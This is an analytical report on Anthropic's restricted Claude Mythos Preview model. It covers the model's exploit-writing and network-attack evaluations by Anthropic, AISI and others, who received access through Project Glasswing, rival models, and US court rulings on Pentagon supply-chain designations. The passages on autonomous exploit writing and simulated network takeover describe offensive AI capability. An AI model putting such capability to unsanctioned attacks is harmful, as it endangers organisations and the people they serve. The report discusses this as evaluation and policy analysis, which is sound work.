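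This made it hard for Anthropic to offer only the useful part of the skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its own tests, that the company had not specifically trained the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the end, but thought attackers might gain first if AI companies released them carelessly.

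### What Anthropic's own tests found

Anthropic's most striking result came from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the browser, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos the old version and told them to write exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times, apparently out of 250.

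The test was easier than attacking a real browser. Anthropic wrote in its system card, a technical report on the model, that it had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost all of the 181 successes also used the same two flaws in Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos still did better than the older models.

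Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos look for flaws that nobody had reported. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If outsiders could do the same, many more people would be capable of a serious attack.

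Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but outsiders could check very few of them in April because developers had fixed fewer than 1%. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The company also published digital fingerprints of its findings for some of the flaws it was keeping secret, so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

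The Next Web wrongly reported that Mythos got over 83% of exploits working on the first try. The figure almost certainly comes from CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos scored 0.83, according to the system card. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 previously discovered flaws and one try at reproducing each, which usually means making the program crash, far short of taking control of a computer. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 even though it could barely write exploits.

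Mythos's success rate at writing exploits depends heavily on the test. It succeeded in about 72% of the Firefox trials, if there were 250 of them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, or 17%, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers developed with contributors from several AI companies. Perhaps a third of the intended flaws in the 898 tasks cannot be exploited in the required way by anyone. Mythos still succeeded on about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, which managed 15.

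### The British evaluation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which presents the results, is the best outside evidence from the weeks around Amodei's visit. On expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

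AISI also built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked some common security software. AISI gave Mythos access to the network at the start and did not penalise it for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Next Web quoted AISI as calling Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models, but those words are not in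 AISI's published evaluation, which calls the model a "step up".

Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems like those that run power stations. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part, so its failure gave the Energy Department little reason for reassurance. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10.

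### Who got Mythos through Project Glasswing

When the programme launched on 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software, most of which it did not name. None of the named partners was a government agency, though Anthropic said it was discussing the model with US officials.

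Members could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic asked members to share what they learned where they could. Its monitoring programs checked for misuse but did not block requests, because blocking would often have stopped legitimate security work.

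The first fixes included the OpenBSD flaw and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

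Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75, and some asked the company to slow down. Part of the delay was normal, since developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

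The programme still grew, and on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a single new member could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people.

Agencies could benefit from all this without having the model. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw in a product the Treasury uses, the Treasury gets the fix in an ordinary update. An agency needed its own access mainly to check software that nobody else would check, such as systems built specially for it, and to find mistakes in how it had set up its networks. Such flaws can matter a great deal in a large department, but they are a smaller problem than the flaws in every operating system and browser.

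### Whether the restricted release was marketing

Withholding a product because it is too powerful is good publicity, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy also made its claims harder to check.

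The sceptics' best example is curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs rely on. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos flagged five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. AISLE, a start-up, said even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than Stenberg's.

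Later figures also made the flaws look less serious than they had in April. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the programme. Among flaws with both ratings available, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

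The research group Epoch AI weighed the claims most carefully in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model writes exploits, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. That is a large advance, and several of the tests came from outside Anthropic.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out a great deal of free computing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it. Mythos's clearest gain was producing fewer false alarms, partly because it could confirm a flaw by exploiting it. That would help an agency short of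 security staff, even if the model found nothing new.

Schneier was probably right that the press had exaggerated how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, but the danger was real. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model and would also give it only to selected companies. Both companies could benefit from the publicity around restricting a model. OpenAI's plan also meant that the government might soon have another supplier.

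### When rivals caught up

According to Boak and O'Brien, Jack Clark did not consider Mythos a "special model". He predicted that rivals would match it within a few months, and OpenAI's results largely confirmed this. The most useful comparison is CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack simulations by the testing company Irregular, because Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different AI companies are comparable.

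| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's 32-step attack | CyScenarioBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Never completed | – | 2% |
| Mythos | April | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | – | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | – | 59% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos and completed AISI's network attack as often as the first version of Mythos the institute tested. Some people concluded that OpenAI had caught up. Epoch AI pointed out that some of the tests had used a weaker, internal version of Mythos, and that both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them. Epoch judged the version that Glasswing members received much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

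The gap had nearly closed by July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, three months after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, apparently scored 27% on CyScenarioBench, just below Mythos. It scored well above Mythos on ExploitGym, but Anthropic's run limited each task to two hours and OpenAI's conditions may have differed, so the margin is uncertain.

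By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had clearly surpassed Mythos on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a CyScenarioBench score of 59%, about twice that of Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests exploits against 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run code from web pages. In May, Mythos had gained full control through 21 of them, when no other model had managed more than two.

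These results show only one rival catching up. Clark had spoken of "other companies", but Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero on CyScenarioBench, according to scores Epoch AI collected in June. If the government wanted an alternative to Anthropic, however, it needed only one, and OpenAI already had an agreement with the Pentagon.

Clark expected Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to take another 12 to 18 months. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that such models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. That was premature. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best one it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and an even older Claude model on long ones.

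But Clark's estimate may be too slow. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October the newer GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. That means March or April, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos. But it could already do some of the same work. Epoch AI used it to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

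### How much Mythos was worth in the negotiations

In April, Anthropic had the best model for writing exploits and decided who could use it. That gave it a strong position with officials who had to judge what a capable attacker might soon be able to do. They could learn part of this from AISI's published results, but an agency had to try the model on its own network to find out how well that network would withstand an attack.

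Anthropic's position was weaker with agencies that mainly wanted to fix vulnerabilities in their software, because they could start with a model already on sale. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. They moved faster than the open-source maintainers, largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. Many agencies were probably limited more by the number of engineers available to check and install fixes than by the quality of the model.

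To say the government "could not do without" Mythos is therefore too strong, but a few months' head start was still valuable. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the programme's purpose as giving defenders a "window of time" before attackers had similar models. An agency that joined in July would have missed much of that window, so the White House had reason to settle the terms of access quickly.

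Anthropic had even more reason to hurry. By July at the latest, another model had matched the one it was offering in April, and Amodei's goals, such as an end to the designations and a dependable place in civilian contracts, would take longer than that to secure. To keep its advantage, the company had to keep producing better models. In June it released Mythos 5, which scored 37% on CyScenarioBench and stayed ahead of OpenAI's published results on that benchmark until September.

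## Whether the supply chain designation was lawful

Anthropic was also asking two courts to strike down the designations, so it did not depend on the White House to remove them. By early December 2026 it had won its challenge to one designation and lost its challenge to the other. Hegseth made both findings on 3 March for much the same reasons, but the statutes are worded differently, and the judges disagreed about what the evidence showed.

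| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon must do first | Find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Make the same written findings; notify the supplier and let it respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| What it permits | Excluding the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Barring the agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
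| Which court reviews it | Federal district court in San Francisco, then the Ninth Circuit | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result so far | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### What the two statutes require

Section 4713 addresses the risk that someone could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information it holds. Section 3252 addresses the risk that an adversary could "subvert" a national security system so as to "degrade" it.

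A spy who hides code in a router would fit both definitions, but a supplier that openly tells its customer what a product will not do is a harder case. "Subvert" almost always implies hostility or deceit, while "manipulate" can be neutral, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument. The Pentagon therefore had a better chance under § 4713, which uses "manipulate".

Before using § 4713, the head of an agency must also find in writing that national security makes the step necessary and that no less intrusive way of reducing the risk is reasonably available. For example, if the Pentagon could deal with the risk by cancelling a contract and telling its contractors to use a different model, it should not need a designation.

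The agency must normally notify the supplier and consider its response before deciding. It may act first if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority", but it must still give the supplier notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency.

Hegseth relied on this exception, and Anthropic received its notice the day after he made his finding. The claim of urgency is open to doubt because the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still sending Anthropic contract language on the day the notice arrived. But the country was at war, and an agency can urgently need to start replacing a product even if it cannot finish quickly.

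Section 3252 gives suppliers no right to a hearing. Congress passed it to deal with threats to Pentagon systems from a global technology industry, and Congress relied on other safeguards. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

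### The legal position on the day of the visit

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It restored the status quo of the morning of 27 February, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration responded by removing its labels from Anthropic and allowing government employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

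The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. The court later put the appeal on hold at both sides' request to wait for a ruling in the D.C. case.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered whether the designation was lawful. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Amodei's own statements also weakened Anthropic's case. The judges quoted his public assurance of 5 March that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and his leaked boast to staff that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes".

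The order did not address whether Hegseth had acted legally. The judges called the issues "novel and difficult", said that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", and sped up the case so that they could hear it in May.

Court documents show that this order left Lin's injunction in place, although some press reports, including The Next Web's, described it as a reversal. The D.C. Circuit was ruling on Anthropic's own request about a different designation and did not mention the injunction in its order. It also has no authority over a district court in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that the government had been complying with the injunction for more than five months. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, may have added to the confusion. Fox News reported a post in which he called the decision a "stay", which the court had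 refused to grant.

When Amodei arrived at the White House on 17 April, only the § 4713 designation was in force. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients around that time that they could do business with both Anthropic and the military, as long as they kept Claude out of the Pentagon work the designation covered. The firm considered Hegseth's wider ban to have "no legal effect" because the government had backed away from it in court. Lin was less confident, pointing out in August that nobody had withdrawn the ban and that the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an order blocking it.

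### Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but that the measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless".

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. If Anthropic showed all three, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

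The government argued that the dispute was over a contract, not speech. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had been arguing in public about how far the government should go in using AI. She had already called that "an important public debate" in March, in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The government did not contest that its measures would deter others from speaking.

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, relied heavily on what officials had written when assessing motive. Hegseth's post of 27 February accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Lin also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the talks became public. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures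 the day after Amodei published his refusal.

The government said it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years, during which it gave the company a high security clearance. She also cited a filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. She concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the "all lawful uses" term.

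That conclusion is hard to accept, because Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February strongly suggests that agreeing would have prevented the designation. The ultimatum is better evidence than a phrase that government lawyers wrote months later. Lin's other evidence is stronger, especially Michael's memorandum, because it was the Pentagon's formal justification and cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for distrusting the company.

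Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. It can sometimes end a contract because of what a contractor has said, if its interest in efficient operations outweighs the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this rule did not apply because the government had done far more than end a contract. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work and tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. She added that the government would lose even if the rule did apply.

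At the hearing, the government's lawyer was reluctant to give a yes or no answer when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

### Due process and the missing steps

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair process before it takes away certain rights. Reputational damage alone does not trigger this protection, but it can when combined with the loss of a legal right. In 1971, the Supreme Court applied this principle to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol.

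Lin found Anthropic's situation similar because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She therefore held that officials should have told the company what they suspected and let it reply first, since they had not shown a real emergency that would justify skipping those steps.

A reply might well have made a difference. Lin called Michael's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, and the company could have cleared it up before the designation.

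She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's 18 August decision in the case of Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". According to Lin, the court held that the government should have notified Hesai and shown it the unclassified evidence before listing it. On 19 August Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a letter about a recent decision, presumably this one. If the Pentagon owed Hesai advance notice, Anthropic could reasonably expect at least as much.

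Lin also found that the designation violated § 3252. She read the law as addressing secret sabotage and hacking, not a company openly stating its contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps:

- Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
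- He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, none of which discussed the alternatives, as the statute requires.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. That seems unlikely, since he had written on 27 February, "This decision is final." But a court cannot easily excuse an official from following a procedure on the ground that he had already made up his mind.

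### The visit as evidence

Lin suspected that the Pentagon had written its justification to fit a decision it had already made. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's four-page memorandum is dated the following Monday. Michael's explanation changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude in the middle of an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions of the model.

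The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated Amodei's White House visit as evidence in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had told the court that he and senior officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos on 17 April, and the government did not explain why it would want to collaborate with a company it considered so dangerous. Judge Lin found the talks inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

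The White House visit is rather weak evidence of what Hegseth believed. It took place more than six weeks after he signed the designation, and the officials who met with Amodei had not made that decision. An agency can also have good reason to test a model from a company it distrusts. Michael's email telling Amodei that they were "very close" is more persuasive, because he sent it two days after the date on his memorandum.

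Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its argument that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But she found that agencies could not lawfully carry out an order meant to punish speech, and that Bessent's Treasury and seven other civilian agencies had acted without legal authority when they cut off Anthropic. She ruled for the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of the office's involvement.

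Lin struck down the § 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction, refusing the government's request for a seven-day delay. Her ruling did not affect the § 4713 designation.

### Hegseth's June confirmation

The D.C. Circuit heard the other case on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson as calling the designation a "spectacular overreach". The other two judges seemed to favour the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

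Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to "forget about all the crazy rhetoric" and the supposed kill switch, because the Pentagon would still be worried that "the model is unpredictable". Lin treated the rhetoric as some of the best evidence of why the government had acted, but Katsas wanted to know whether a sensible reason remained without it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

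Meanwhile, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a chance to respond and reconsidered its decision. Hegseth confirmed the designation, and the D.C. Circuit's docket shows that Anthropic told the court on 4 June that it had received the decision. The court then combined the original case with a second petition from Anthropic and took further written arguments until early August.

The confirmation helped the government, which could now say that Anthropic had received the hearing required by § 4713, although late. The hearing may have been of little value, since the official reviewing the decision had called it final in February. For the rest of the case, however, the judges were considering a decision that Hegseth had made after receiving the company's objections.

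### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed the kind of risk § 4713 covers.

Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at foreign governments and other bad actors, so a designation required some sort of ill intent. The majority disagreed, writing that the designation could rest on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in the case. Neither definition includes a bad motive.

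Suppose an officer asks Claude to help plan a lawful operation, and the model declines because of principles Anthropic trained into it. Under the majority's definitions, Anthropic has arranged the product in a way that denies the officer a function, even though nobody hacked it and the company may have had the best of motives. For the officer, the result may be the same as if an enemy had interfered.

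The majority cited three pieces of evidence that this might happen: Claude's built-in restrictions, its past refusals of government requests and the disagreement over its use in an overseas operation. The judges found that these facts justified a complete exclusion and thought a court should defer to the Pentagon on national security.

Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government, had similarly argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage". Anthropic had many more supporters, including retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, but they did not persuade the majority.

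The statute's wording gives Katsas some support. Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713, although it had used "an adversary" in the older law. It also put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items don't require malice.

The majority's definition covers nearly everything a software company does. Every developer arranges and controls how its product works, and every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If this counts as manipulation, the definition excludes almost no one. Suppliers would then have to rely for protection on the requirements of necessity and less intrusive measures, where judges are most likely to defer to the Pentagon.

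The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the company had received due process because the Pentagon notified it promptly, explained its reasons and then let it contest the exclusion. On free speech, it found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. She used the same methods of interpretation and the law's history to conclude that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest the kind of conduct the list covers, so a reader would expect "otherwise manipulate" to refer to similar conduct.

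She also objected to how the majority's "sterilized definition" would affect ordinary contractors. Under that definition, a company that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A law about the risk of something going wrong would then apply to suppliers who were following their contracts.

The majority could answer that the Pentagon can act only on a restriction that threatens national security, which a user limit on office software normally would not. But Henderson's reading fits the term "supply chain risk" better, because the term usually refers to dangers hidden from the buyer, and a limitation written into the contract is not hidden.

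According to CCIA, her dissent addressed only the meaning of the statute. It therefore does not directly support Lin's view that the designation was retaliation or that Anthropic should have received a hearing first.

### What each court made of Anthropic's refusal

All the judges knew that Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" term on 26 February. They drew very different conclusions from it.

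Lin thought the refusal showed that Anthropic was unlikely to be a saboteur. The company had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, explained why, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Someone planning to tamper with military software would have more reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. She also did not believe the refusal was the real reason for the punishment, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions before the dispute became public.

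Katsas and Rao thought Anthropic's refusal supported the government's position on free speech, because a customer may stop dealing with a supplier that rejects an essential term. They thought it also supported the government's position on the statute, because it showed that Anthropic was prepared to limit what the military could do with Claude. The majority did not need to decide whether the company might ever deceive the Pentagon. Henderson, like Lin, saw an open disagreement over a contract, and she did not think Congress had given the Pentagon the designation power for winning such disagreements.

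Lin and the majority could both be right about what the statutes mean, because a supplier that openly restricts its product might "manipulate" it under § 4713 without being an "adversary" that would "subvert" it under § 3252.

The two courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin considered the designation together with Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from anyone who dealt with the military. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from Pentagon work. But Lin found that speech had also motivated the § 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

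The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the broader measures. A disagreement over weapons and surveillance does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold equipment to the army should be barred from selling anything to Anthropic. The government admitted that Hegseth had no statutory power to impose that ban. The evidence is less clear for the designation itself, because Hegseth had privately threatened to impose it if Anthropic refused the term.

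The majority's answer on free speech is also incomplete. It contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for AI regulation, but Lin's finding was mainly about the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. Hegseth might not have cared about Amodei's views on regulation but still wanted to punish him for airing the dispute in the press.

### The request for a rehearing and the California appeal

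On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, as Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) reported. It sought a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its main complaint, that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress requires, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. The Hesai decision would be an obvious one to cite for the argument about notice.

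Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic may have a better chance of getting one than most petitioners. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still undecided then. A rehearing would not automatically lift the designation, which has remained in force since March because the judges refused to suspend it.

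In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still on hold when Lin gave her final ruling. The two sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, which came on 25 September, so the reason for the hold no longer applies. Lin's permanent injunction has also replaced the March injunction, which was temporary, and the government would normally have to appeal against the permanent one separately.

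If the Ninth Circuit reviews Lin's ruling, the government will probably rely on that court's 2026 decision in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The court sided with the government despite hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points issued with an executive order, because the judges thought Trump would have issued the order anyway. Lin distinguished the case on the ground that the hostile language about Anthropic was in the measures themselves. That is true of the two social media posts. The formal letter that Hegseth signed on 3 March was drier, but it rested on a memorandum in which Michael complained about the press.

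## Whether the talks changed policy: April to July 2026

The Pentagon did not soften its position after the visit, and by early June Hegseth had confirmed the designation that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing. Officials outside the Pentagon had more freedom to change course. In the ten weeks after the visit, they let at least one more agency use Mythos and objected to Anthropic's plans for other customers. In June they forced the company to withdraw two newer models for about two and a half weeks.

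### Which agencies got Mythos

The Office of Management and Budget had begun preparing before Amodei arrived. Gregory Barbaccia sent his email about a "modified version" of Mythos on Tuesday 14 April. Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* lists the Pentagon, the Treasury and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State among the recipients. On the day of the visit, a spokesperson for the office denied in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) that any policy change was under way.

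A few agencies had the model anyway, so they must have got it without waiting for the budget office.

| Agency | Access to Mythos | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Using it by 19 April | Two unnamed sources |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body | Testing it by 21 April | Press reports |
| Treasury | Negotiating for it on 21 April | Unattributed report |
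| CISA | None on 21 April; full access by about the second week of June | Unnamed sources, including a US official |
| Other civilian agencies | Some still blocked in June | Unnamed sources |

CISA therefore waited about eight weeks after the visit for full access to Mythos Preview. The official told Defense One that even then, CISA had no clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

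Technology chiefs at other agencies blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that Sean Cairncross runs. Five people described the chiefs' complaints in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). One said there was a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic and that many chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. Another said Cairncross's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. Anthropic itself had briefed the technology chiefs in early May.

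Wiles and Bessent may have agreed on 17 April that civilian agencies should have Mythos, but the rest of the White House was slow to act. This may be partly because Cairncross and the Treasury were both negotiating with Anthropic in April, as Axios reported, and disagreed about who should lead.

### The objection to wider private access

Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies and other organisations to Project Glasswing. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) reports that an unnamed administration official said on 29 April that the White House had told the company it disagreed. The Wall Street Journal had reported the objection first. Its unnamed sources said officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use of Mythos. The White House also had a security reason for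 caution, because a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

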